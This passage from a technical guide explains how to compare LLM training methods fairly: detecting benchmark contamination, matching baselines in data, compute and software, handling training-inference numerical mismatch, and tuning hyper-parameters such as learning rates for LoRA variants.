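Contamination can even reverse a training method's effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of the test solutions if pre-training had included fewer than 10 copies, and worsened them if it had included more. The heavily contaminated models lost more by forgetting memorised solutions than they gained from the training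 problems.

### The partial-prompt test

A model that has memorised a problem can often finish it from the opening words. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to test Qwen2.5. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
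|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mathematical skill can hardly explain how Qwen2.5 completed half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. It completed none of the problems in AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which came out after the model. But it also completed very few of the problems in Minerva, which is older than the model, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't show that a model has memorised it.

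Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models reached the right answer from the incomplete problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the whole problems and 53.6% when given the incomplete ones, so it kept about three quarters of its score. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor control because it solved only 1.6% of the whole problems and 2.4% of the incomplete ones. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer control. It solved 43.6% of the whole problems and 15.0% of the incomplete ones, so it kept about a third of its score.

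### Random rewards on problems nobody had seen

To test whether memorisation explained Qwen's gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate problems that could not have leaked. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, contains arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, built from the whole numbers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for testing.

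The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 6,490 and the model gives 6,590, it loses the first half of the credit but almost none of the second, so it scores about 0.49.

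With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding a wrong majority answer produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Reversing the rewards, so that better answers received lower rewards, quickly ruined performance. On MATH-500, by contrast, both random and wrong-majority rewards had clearly raised the same model's score.

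Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of Qwen's gains from such rewards. Their experiment supports this, but it changed other things besides contamination. RandomCalculation has no word problems to interpret, and its scores measure how close answers are to the correct one rather than the share that are correct. Either difference might also make random rewards less useful.

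*Spurious Rewards Paradox* provides more direct evidence about recall. It tracked perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. One would expect this pattern if training strengthened a direct route from the problem to a stored answer. However, when the study analysed the model's internal workings, it treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, though the model may have learned to solve some of them.

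Mao and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from the RandomCalculation results, that training can make a model better at answering questions on a familiar benchmark without making it better at new problems. Gupta and Joshi list contamination as one of three competing explanations and call the question open. Contamination is a problem beyond this dispute, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

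### Practice on the same type of question

A model can also have an advantage without having seen any test problems. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of what the test will involve, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pre-training data. This makes models hard to compare, though they don't regard it as cheating.

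In a comparison of 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones at equal pre-training compute by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K. Memorised test problems or training on similar questions could have produced these leads.

To separate the two, the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Newer and older models scored about the same in this format. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to the other format shrank the newer models' lead to less than 1 point. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily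 have more knowledge.

Memory can depend on format too, so this result alone doesn't rule out contamination. But practice is the more likely explanation, because the leads shrank when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems). The leads fell to about half a point on MMLU and GSM8K, and to 1.4 points or less on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. The researchers also created a lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models on task data. Those models led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared after all of the older models were given further task training.

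When two training methods start from the same base model, the model's earlier practice on the test task is the same for both, but the methods may add different amounts. If method M's training data contains multiple-choice questions and the baseline's does not, M may score higher on MMLU for that reason alone. Giving both trained models the same task training afterwards, as in train-before-test, shows how much of M's lead remains.

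### Four checks and how they fail

Researchers can run these checks on the base model before they train anything.

| Check | What it can miss | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: show part of each problem and compare the model's ending with the real one | Reworded or translated copies, and memories that later training has covered up | An earlier checkpoint of the same model completes far more problems |
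| Dated problems: use problems published after the model's training data ends | New problems that closely resemble old ones | A search of older sources finds near copies |
| Generated problems: have a program write new ones | Earlier practice on the same type of problem | Scores rise sharply after brief training on other generated problems |
| Rewritten items: change the wording or the numbers | Memorised methods that still work after the change | The score holds when only the wording changes but drops when the numbers change |

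Completion tests work best on models that have only been pre-trained. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of them, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. Wu and colleagues also found that adding the official chat template, the text that normally surrounds a user's message, cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on incomplete problems from 53.6% to 20.2%. Showing too much of the problem can suggest contamination where there is none. Given the first 80%, the same model completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems, probably because some endings are easy to guess. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that surface text matching also misses translated copies.

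New problems can be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them is weak evidence of contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and 7.0% on LiveMathBench, but the instruction-tuned Llama's score also fell, from 43.6% to 3.0%, so LiveMathBench is much harder. Difficulty could also explain why spurious rewards produced smaller gains on AIME 2025.

Using generated problems keeps individual test items from leaking, but a model can still be trained on the same kinds of problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) trained five models on problems from its own generator, and their scores rose with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Generators also tend to cover narrow skills, so a gain on RandomCalculation supports a claim about arithmetic but is weak evidence of improvement in competition mathematics.

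Rewriting test problems can expose memorisation clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed either the wording or the numbers in MATH problems, even their most contaminated models dropped to about 0%, the same as the clean ones. But those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve hardly any of the problems without having memorised them. A larger model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes or make a problem harder, so researchers should run the rewritten problems on a model that shows no sign of contamination. If that model loses as many points as the model being tested, the rewriting is the likely reason.

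### What statistical detectors add

Other methods look for traces of training in the probabilities a model assigns to text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One part of the study used samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, and models with published training data.

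- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect data with similar data the model has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases, but gave false alarms in other tests, where the two sets differed in kind.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** generates its own comparison data. It was right in 12 cases, because 2,000 documents were too few to generate realistic text.
- **CoDeC** checks whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it less confident. It was right in 16 cases, but only because it labelled all 32 as contaminated.

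Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that published training data is still the most reliable evidence of whether a model has seen a test. Most developers don't publish theirs, so *BenchChecker* (2026) uses only a model's written output and can be used on closed models. It covers bug-fixing benchmarks, including the kind of test that OpenAI stopped reporting because of contamination concerns.

If a check run after training finds no contamination, that is only weak evidence that the base model had not seen the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even a short GRPO run weakened the signals most detectors rely on, while the inflated scores remained.

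Test problems can also leak into the RL data itself, which would contaminate one method and not the other. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors performed close to chance on such leaks. They instead prompt the model for a second, different solution and compare its token-by-token uncertainty across the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on a solution path that training rewarded. This method did better than the existing detectors, but anyone who has the RL data can more simply search it for test problems.

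*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers who pre-train their own base model plant a few test problems in the training data at known rates. The model's behaviour on these problems shows how strongly it memorises, and developers can use this to correct its inflated test score. The paper compares ways of making the correction mainly in simulation.

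The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that no single detector covers every type of contamination. It recommends reporting what the check examined, how often it gives false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training-data cutoff.

### Comparing the gain on old and new problems

When comparing methods, it is useful to measure how much M's lead changes between problems the base model may have seen and problems it cannot have seen. Suppose M beats GRPO by 58% to 50% on old problems, but only by 31% to 29% on new ones. The lead could have fallen from 8 points to 2 because the base model had memorised answers to the old problems, or because the new problems are harder.

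An older model whose training data ended before either set appeared can help separate these explanations. If it scores 40% on the old problems and 20% on the new ones, the new ones are harder. Researchers can then use its results, averaged over many attempts, to pick old problems that are about as hard as the new ones. If M leads by only 2 points on those as well, difficulty is enough to explain the change, but if M still leads by 8, memorisation becomes more likely.

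This check requires many problems. With 500 problems in each set and independent scores, the change in M's lead has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so a fall of 6 points could easily be chance. When there are too few new problems, researchers can repeat the comparison on a base model whose training data is public and does not contain the test.

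## Matching the baseline in data, compute and code

To isolate the effect of a training method, researchers have to run the baseline themselves, starting from the same base model and changing only the method. Using another team's released model as the baseline takes less compute but leaves more differences uncontrolled. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for agent research, cites Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how training averages over answers of different lengths. On AIME 2024, its developers reported a lead of 7.3 points over the released model SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 points over Prime-Zero-7B. *Rollout Cards* attributes both leads to the change in averaging. But that change is the same in both comparisons, so the 8.4-point difference between the leads must come from the choice of baseline.

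### What can differ unnoticed

| What can differ | How it can favour one method | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One method's code comes with more problems, or better-filtered ones | Use the same problems for both |
| Tokens | One method generates more text for each answer it trains on | Record tokens generated and tokens trained on separately |
| Wall-clock time | An extra model or calculation slows each step | Time both methods on the same hardware |
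| Memory | One method needs more GPUs | Count GPU-hours (GPUs multiplied by hours) |
| Code library | Default settings differ under the same name | Run both methods in one version of one library |
| Numerical precision | One run rounds numbers more coarsely | Use the same number format for both |
| Checkpoint selection | One method gets its best checkpoint and the other its last | Apply one rule to both, using separate validation problems |

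Token counts can differ even when batch sizes match. In GRPO, problems whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong provide no training signal. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) explains that DAPO keeps drawing new problems until the batch contains only ones that do. If a third of problems provide no signal, DAPO needs answers to 96 problems to fill a batch of 64, so it generates about 50% more text than GRPO in the same number of steps.

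Two papers that both report training "with GRPO" may have used different algorithms. *Rollout Cards* reports that the defaults differ between three common libraries (TRL, verl and OpenRLHF), and that TRL alone offers five incompatible variants. Even with the same training seed, reward curves diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, a program that generates the answers for training. In another reported fault, the generator returned empty answers and training continued. Reading some of the answers from both runs can help catch such faults.

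Choosing the best checkpoint for only one method gives that method an artificial lead, as does choosing benchmarks after seeing the results. With ten equally good checkpoints and independent noise of 1 point, the lead from choosing the best checkpoint averages about 1.5 points. A peak score can also hide a later collapse, and the method ahead at an early checkpoint may not end up ahead.

### What "equal budget" can mean

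Suppose method M reaches the baseline's score in 20% fewer steps, but each step takes 30% longer. Its total time is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the baseline's, so M takes 4% longer. M would save time only if each step took less than 25% longer, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

Measuring the budget differently can change the result of the comparison. Suppose M's steps are slower because it samples 12 answers per problem instead of 8, and M needs 10 GPUs instead of 8 to have enough memory.

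| Budget measure | M's use relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Steps, or problems drawn | 0.80 |
| Wall-clock time | 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 |
| Answers generated | 0.8 × 12/8 = 1.20 |
| GPU-hours | 1.04 × 10/8 = 1.30 |

M is the better choice for someone who has few problems to train on, but not for someone who pays by the GPU-hour. A paper that reported only training steps would show a 20% saving.

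Comparisons at equal training steps are common. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, the older algorithm it derives from, by training Qwen2.5-3B on an arithmetic puzzle for 250 steps with each. The final rewards were nearly level, at 0.5747 for GRPO and 0.5665 for PPO. However, PPO also trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward of an unfinished answer. Matching steps doesn't account for the extra memory and time this takes.

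The choice of measure doesn't always matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found that each step took more GPU-hours as answers grew longer during training, but plotting scores against either measure led to similar conclusions because steps and GPU-hours rose together in a regular way. This might not hold when one method produces much longer answers than the other.

The size of the budget can also decide which method wins. Khatri and colleagues describe how a score rises during RL with the curve

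R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the score before training.
- A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B is how steeply the score rises.

For example, suppose two methods start from 30% and both have B = 1. M has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the baseline has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, M leads by 40.0% to 37.5%. They are tied at 3,000, and at 8,000 the baseline leads by 51.8% to 47.8%. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals with larger batches and with longer answers, both of which slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way, so a smaller difference between ceilings is little evidence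 that one method is better.

The same problem appeared earlier in pre-training research. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) found that the gains from several supposedly efficient training methods vanished when the baseline had the same time budget and a learning rate that decayed fully within it.

### Which baseline supports which claim

The size and meaning of a gain depend on the baseline. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (March 2026), Carrino, Sassella and colleagues proposed RGRA, a simplified version of GRPO without clipping or probability ratios. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. The table shows RGRA's lead over other options on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, measured by average score across five English mathematics benchmarks.

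| Baseline | Score (%) | RGRA's lead (points) | Claim that a fair lead would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.7 | +10.6 | RL adds something that imitating solutions does not |
| The vendor's instruction-tuned model | 32.8 | +5.5 | The new model is better than the one already available |
| RAFT, a simple method that fine-tunes on the model's own best answers | 36.0 | +2.3 | The more complex method is worth the trouble |
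| GRPO, the previous method | 37.3 | +1.0 | The new method improves on current practice |

The largest lead, over supervised fine-tuning, is the least informative because fine-tuning left the model 5.1 points worse than before training. Almost any method that did no damage would have beaten it. The fine-tuning run also used a learning rate ten times as high as the RL runs, which may have caused some of the damage. Supervised fine-tuning is a useful baseline only if researchers have seriously tried to make it work. Even on the same problems, the two methods don't receive the same information, because supervised fine-tuning learns from worked solutions while RL needs only the final answers.

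Here the vendor's instruction-tuned model was also the base model, so the 5.5 points measure the effect of the extra training. When training starts instead from a model that has only been pre-trained, the vendor may have used far more data and compute for its own instruction-tuned version, often without publishing either. A new model that beats that version is competitive, but a loss could come from the difference in data and compute rather than from the method.

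The most relevant baselines for a new method are usually the previous method and the simplest plausible one. A simple method's performance can depend on the task. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ on tasks where a model takes many actions before it receives a reward. Unlike GRPO, REINFORCE++ does not score each answer against others for the same problem. A model with 3 billion parameters trained with GRPO outscored one with 7 billion trained with REINFORCE++.

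### Removing one component at a time

A new method often changes several things at once. To find out which changes matter, researchers can remove one component, retrain, and compare the result with the full method.

Carrino and colleagues removed clipping and probability ratios from GRPO. The resulting method, RGRA, scored higher than GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons (nine benchmarks for each of three models), tied in one and scored lower in nine. This is stronger evidence that GRPO doesn't need clipping than that RGRA is better. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, RGRA would win at least 17 of the 26 untied comparisons about 8% of the time. Its advantage also came from the two Qwen models, where it won 13 of 18 comparisons, while on Llama it won four and lost four.

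Removing a component is an informative test only if the component affected training. Clipping acts only when a token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answer. At the first update on a new batch, no probabilities have changed yet, so GRPO and RGRA adjust the weights in exactly the same way. They can differ only if GRPO makes further updates on the same batch. Carrino and colleagues don't list the number of updates per batch among their settings. If they made only one, the differences between the GRPO and RGRA results are noise.

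Carrino and colleagues also tested training only on answers that scored above their group's average. This reduced the average score on the English benchmarks from 25.6% to 17.0% on the smallest Qwen model, but only from 20.1% to 19.8% on Llama. Using raw rewards, without subtracting the group average, lowered scores by between 1.1 and 6.4 points. They conclude that GRPO needs both negative feedback and the comparison within each group.

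*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) replaced the group average reward in GRPO with a constant b. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the model learns only from correct answers if b = 0 and only from wrong ones if b = 1. On science questions, both variants matched standard GRPO at pass@1, whether training used 8 problems or 1,024.

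Theory predicts this result when batches are large. If π(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y, the constant contributes on average

Σ π(y) · b · ∇log π(y) = b · ∇Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases a quantity. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the constant doesn't affect the average update. It changes how much individual updates vary, which matters more in small batches.

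This may explain part of the disagreement. The raw-reward variant that Carrino and colleagues tested is close to training with b = 0, but they list a batch size of 24, while Rahman and colleagues used 64 problems per batch. The label "positive-only" also covers two different changes. Carrino and colleagues subtracted the group average and then discarded the negative scores, which weakens learning on easy problems. When seven of eight answers are correct, the average update is about an eighth as large as in GRPO.

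Earlier, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that learning only from wrong answers worked better than standard GRPO. Rahman and colleagues point out that those gains were mostly in pass@k and in mathematics, so the two results may not conflict. They also suggest that implementation could have contributed, because clipping can bias the updates. Their set-up largely avoids clipping by training only on fresh answers, but they did not test whether clipping explains the difference.

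A component's effect can also depend on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Removing it from their final recipe made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model, though the more precise arithmetic did help a larger model. If either of two components can prevent a problem on its own, removing them one at a time makes both look useless. Researchers can check for this by removing both together.

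### When the sampling and training software disagree

RL software usually runs the same model in two programs. One, such as vLLM, is built for speed and generates the answers. The other calculates how probable each token was and updates the weights. The programs round numbers at different points and add them in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In effect, the model trains on answers that a slightly different model generated.

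Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared the effect of this mismatch with the effect of the algorithm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. With BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, training accuracy peaked at these levels before collapsing:

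| Method | In verl | In Oat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 84% |
| GRPO with a token-level correction for the mismatch | 82% | 88% |

The correction added 9 points in one library and 4 in the other. Moving plain GRPO from verl to Oat added 11, more than the correction added in either library. Researchers who compared plain GRPO in Oat with the corrected version in verl would have concluded that the correction was harmful.

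The number format had a larger effect than either. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, another 16-bit format. With FP16 in both programs, training accuracy reached about 99%, and the algorithms became almost indistinguishable. The effect on new problems was smaller. On AIME 2024, the best corrected method in BF16 scored 34%, compared with 39% for training in FP16. According to Qi and colleagues, the corrections also take about 25% of training compute, so a comparison at equal steps would favor them.

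*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch by changing only the program that generates the answers. With vLLM, the validation reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 late in training. It reached 0.534 with a program that exactly reproduced the training software's probabilities. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction implied by the rewards, compared with none when the programs matched.

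Small details can make training collapse. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) switched compilation, which merges several calculations into one, on or off in each program. Training was stable when both programs used the same setting and collapsed when they differed. In four Qwen-family models, matching the rounding in just one part of the calculation prevented collapse. In the three models they measured, this reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22%, so the average is a poor predictor of collapse.

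Rounding errors can also lower a method's accuracy if its code doesn't handle them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that limits how much weight a token can receive. For tokens that the model was almost certain about, the limit became finer than the precision of the stored probabilities, so the correction acted on rounding errors. Without a fix, average accuracy dropped from 34.78% to 29.02%. A baseline reimplemented without the fix would have looked almost 6 points worse.

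Researchers disagree about the cause. Qi and colleagues blame BF16, but Ke and colleagues kept training stable while still using it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the mismatch as an optimisation failure that grows during training, and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps training stable.

Comparing two methods doesn't require settling this dispute. If the methods run on different software, the mismatch is a confounder and can account for the whole gain. If they share software, M may still win only because it is less affected by the mismatch. Researchers can test this by repeating the comparison in FP16 or with matching programs. If M's lead disappears, M was mainly compensating for rounding errors. This compensation is useful to anyone whose software has the same problem, but it doesn't show that M is a better way to learn from rewards.

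## Deciding whether all methods share the same hyper-parameters

After matching the base model, data, compute and code, researchers still have to choose hyper-parameters for each method. In a fixed-setting comparison, every method runs with the same learning rate, batch size and other settings. In a tuned comparison, researchers search for good values separately for each method. The method that performs best can differ between the two designs, most often because of the learning rate.

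### The case for and against a shared setting

When all methods share the same hyper-parameters, only the method changes, so the comparison estimates the recipe-specific treatment effect that König and colleagues define. If M and the baseline use different learning rates, either the method or the rate could explain a difference in scores.

Fixed settings also require much less compute. Ten methods with three training seeds each need 30 runs at a single learning rate, but 390 runs at 13 learning rates. Many people who use a method never tune it, so they care how well it works at its default settings.

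Sharing one setting across methods can be unfair because the setting may suit one method better than another. Researchers often take the setting from an earlier paper or from developing their own method. If they tune their method, find that it works best at a low learning rate, and then run the baseline at the same rate to be fair, only their method has been tuned.

In an invented example, two methods are each run at two learning rates, 2e-4 (0.0002) and 2e-5 (0.00002).

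| Learning rate | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-4 | 70 | 65 | A by 5 points |
| 2e-5 | 66 | 70.3 | B by 4.3 points |
| The better rate for each method | 70 | 70.3 | B by 0.3 points |

A paper that used only a learning rate of 2e-4 would conclude that A is clearly better, and one that used only 2e-5 would conclude the opposite. Both would have measured a real effect, but claiming that the effect holds at other learning rates would be a failure of external validity.

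Unequal tuning distorted comparisons before large language models existed. More complex designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM, an earlier type of neural network for text, until Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that careful tuning explained two of the published improvements. With fair tuning, the standard LSTM performed better than the more complex designs. Comparisons of optimisers can mislead in the same way when AdamW, the usual baseline, is under-tuned.

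### Choosing the comparison by the question

Neither design is always right, because they answer different questions. Let S(h) be a method's average score over training seeds with hyper-parameters h.

| Question | Quantity to compare | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which method is better at this setting? | S(h) for each method at the same h | Someone who has to use this setting |
| Which method can reach the higher score? | The maximum of S(h) for each method | A developer who will tune any method thoroughly |
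| Which method is better after n trial runs? | The expected score of the setting each method's search selects | Someone who can afford only a few trials |

In the example, the answer to the first question is A or B depending on the setting, and the answer to the second is a near tie. Answering the third requires knowing how researchers would choose the trial settings.

A claim that a method M "outperforms" a baseline usually implies that M would still be ahead if the baseline were properly tuned, and results at one shared setting can't support that. A claim that M works well without tuning requires running each method at its own recommended defaults on several models and tasks. A "best achievable" score is only the best in the hyper-parameter range searched, so a paper that reports one should state the range.

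### Opposite LoRA variants that both beat LoRA

Variants of LoRA show how much this choice can matter. Plain LoRA corrects a weight matrix W by adding the product BA of two small matrices. B starts at zero, so the correction does too. PiSSA instead splits W into components, uses the largest ones as the starting values of B and A, and freezes the rest. MiLoRA does the same with the smallest components. Both methods' developers reported gains over plain LoRA on what appeared to be the same benchmarks, despite their opposite initializations.

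In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) traced this contradiction to batch size, the number of examples in each update. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, tested it on GSM8K, and searched for the best learning rate at every batch size. PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches and lost to it with small ones. The original MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper, so each method had been tested at a batch size that suited it. Changing the batch size alone moved accuracy by more than 10%, and plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both variants.

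Larger batches also meant fewer updates in these experiments, because every run made one pass through the same data. Lee and Lee repeated the test with the same number of updates and still found that batch size mattered, though they could not entirely rule out an effect of the number of updates.

### Sixty-four studies and ten methods

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined how earlier studies compared LoRA variants with plain LoRA. They collected 10 preprints and 54 papers from major conferences and journals. They counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned only if a study tried at least three values for plain LoRA. For the rank (the size of the small matrices), the minimum was two.

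Of the 64 studies, the researchers classed 46 as using a fixed learning rate, including some that tried two rates, such as the MiLoRA and LoRA-GA papers. Only one study varied all three hyper-parameters. These counts are approximate because some papers described their settings incompletely. Many of the studies that did tune reported only the best score, so readers cannot tell whether the search covered each method's best range.

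They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five change the starting values of the small matrices (PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and Init[AB]), three change the form of the correction (DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA), and LoFT changes how the optimiser updates it. The four base models had 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and had only been pre-trained. The tasks were mathematics, commonsense reasoning, programming and following instructions. They tried four learning rates for each factor of ten.

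The table shows part of the results for plain LoRA and PiSSA on Qwen3-0.6B in mathematics, at rank 128 and batch size 64. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-6 | 21.48 | 38.13 | +16.65 |
| 2e-5 | 48.37 | 49.43 | +1.06 |
| 6.3e-5 | 49.27 | 48.44 | −0.83 |
| 2e-4 | 49.60 | 43.84 | −5.76 |
| 6.3e-4 | 47.08 | 34.37 | −12.71 |
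| Best rate for each | 49.60 | 49.43 | −0.17 |

PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's. When both methods used the same rate, PiSSA could score almost 17 points higher than LoRA or almost 13 points lower, depending on the rate. When each method's rate was tuned separately, their scores differed by less than 0.2 points. The peak scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

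The pattern was the same on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. In mathematics, with rank and batch size both at 128, PiSSA scored 29.84% and LoRA 22.69% at a learning rate of 2e-5. When each method used its best learning rate, LoRA scored 35.66% and PiSSA 35.31%.

Lee and colleagues report that the methods' peak scores fall within 1–2% of each other. The gap between the best and worst method was 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B in mathematics and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. For Llama-2-7B in programming, the gap was 1.75 points, with plain LoRA lowest at 36.68% and Init[AB] highest at 38.43%. The researchers ran each Llama setting only once, so we can't tell from those results whether a small advantage is real or due to chance.

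There is also less evidence for some methods than for others. Only the experiments with Qwen3-0.6B in mathematics and Gemma-3-1B in commonsense reasoning included all ten methods. Most other experiments compared plain LoRA with four variants, and the instruction-following test covered only LoRA and DoRA. Settings such as the warm-up period, when the learning rate rises from zero, mostly followed the PiSSA paper and stayed the same throughout, though other choices might suit other variants better.

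A separate study, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), supports the main conclusion with more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants across 22 tasks, including image classification. The methods were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyper-parameters, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most variants. Lee and colleagues mention a possible exception, LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% over LoRA after a thorough search of learning rates. A variant could also have advantages other than accuracy, such as preserving more of the base model's knowledge.

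### What a small tuning budget would find

The Qwen3-0.6B scores also show how a limited budget can change the comparison. Lee and colleagues tested 13 learning rates between 2e-6 and 2e-3. Someone with a smaller budget might pick some of these rates at random, try each one, and keep the best result.

| Rates tried | Expected LoRA score (%) | Expected PiSSA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
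| 3 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
| All 13 | 49.6 | 49.4 |

PiSSA is the better choice for someone who tries a single random rate, but its advantage disappears with three tries. The result also depends on the range of rates. Without the two lowest, LoRA would be ahead even after one try, by 41.7% to 41.2%. A claim about performance under a small budget therefore needs to state the number of trials and the values they were drawn from.

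Few people choose a learning rate at random, so the width of each method's good range is also useful to know. Plain LoRA scored within 1 point of its peak at five neighbouring rates, PiSSA at four and MiLoRA at six. At a very high rate of 1.1e-3 on Llama-2-7B, plain LoRA's mathematics score fell to zero, while PiSSA still scored 27.83%. This is a different kind of robustness, and it matters only to someone who might use such a high rate.

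When researchers can tune only one hyper-parameter, the learning rate is usually the best choice. With the learning rate fixed at 2e-5, PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B scored at most 16.1% in mathematics across three batch sizes. Tuning the rate raised the score to about 20.6% at each batch size. Lee and Lee found that batch size had a much larger effect, even after tuning the learning rate. Very large batches may explain part of this disagreement, since Lee and colleagues also saw the best scores of LoRA and PiSSA fall at batch sizes of 256 and above.

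Using the same learning rate for every method doesn't always make their updates comparable. LoRA multiplies its correction by a scaling factor, and changing this factor has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. According to Lee and colleagues, the MiLoRA paper used a factor of 2 for plain LoRA and 1 for MiLoRA and PiSSA. Its methods would therefore not have had equivalent settings even at the same learning rate.

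### Why the best learning rates differ

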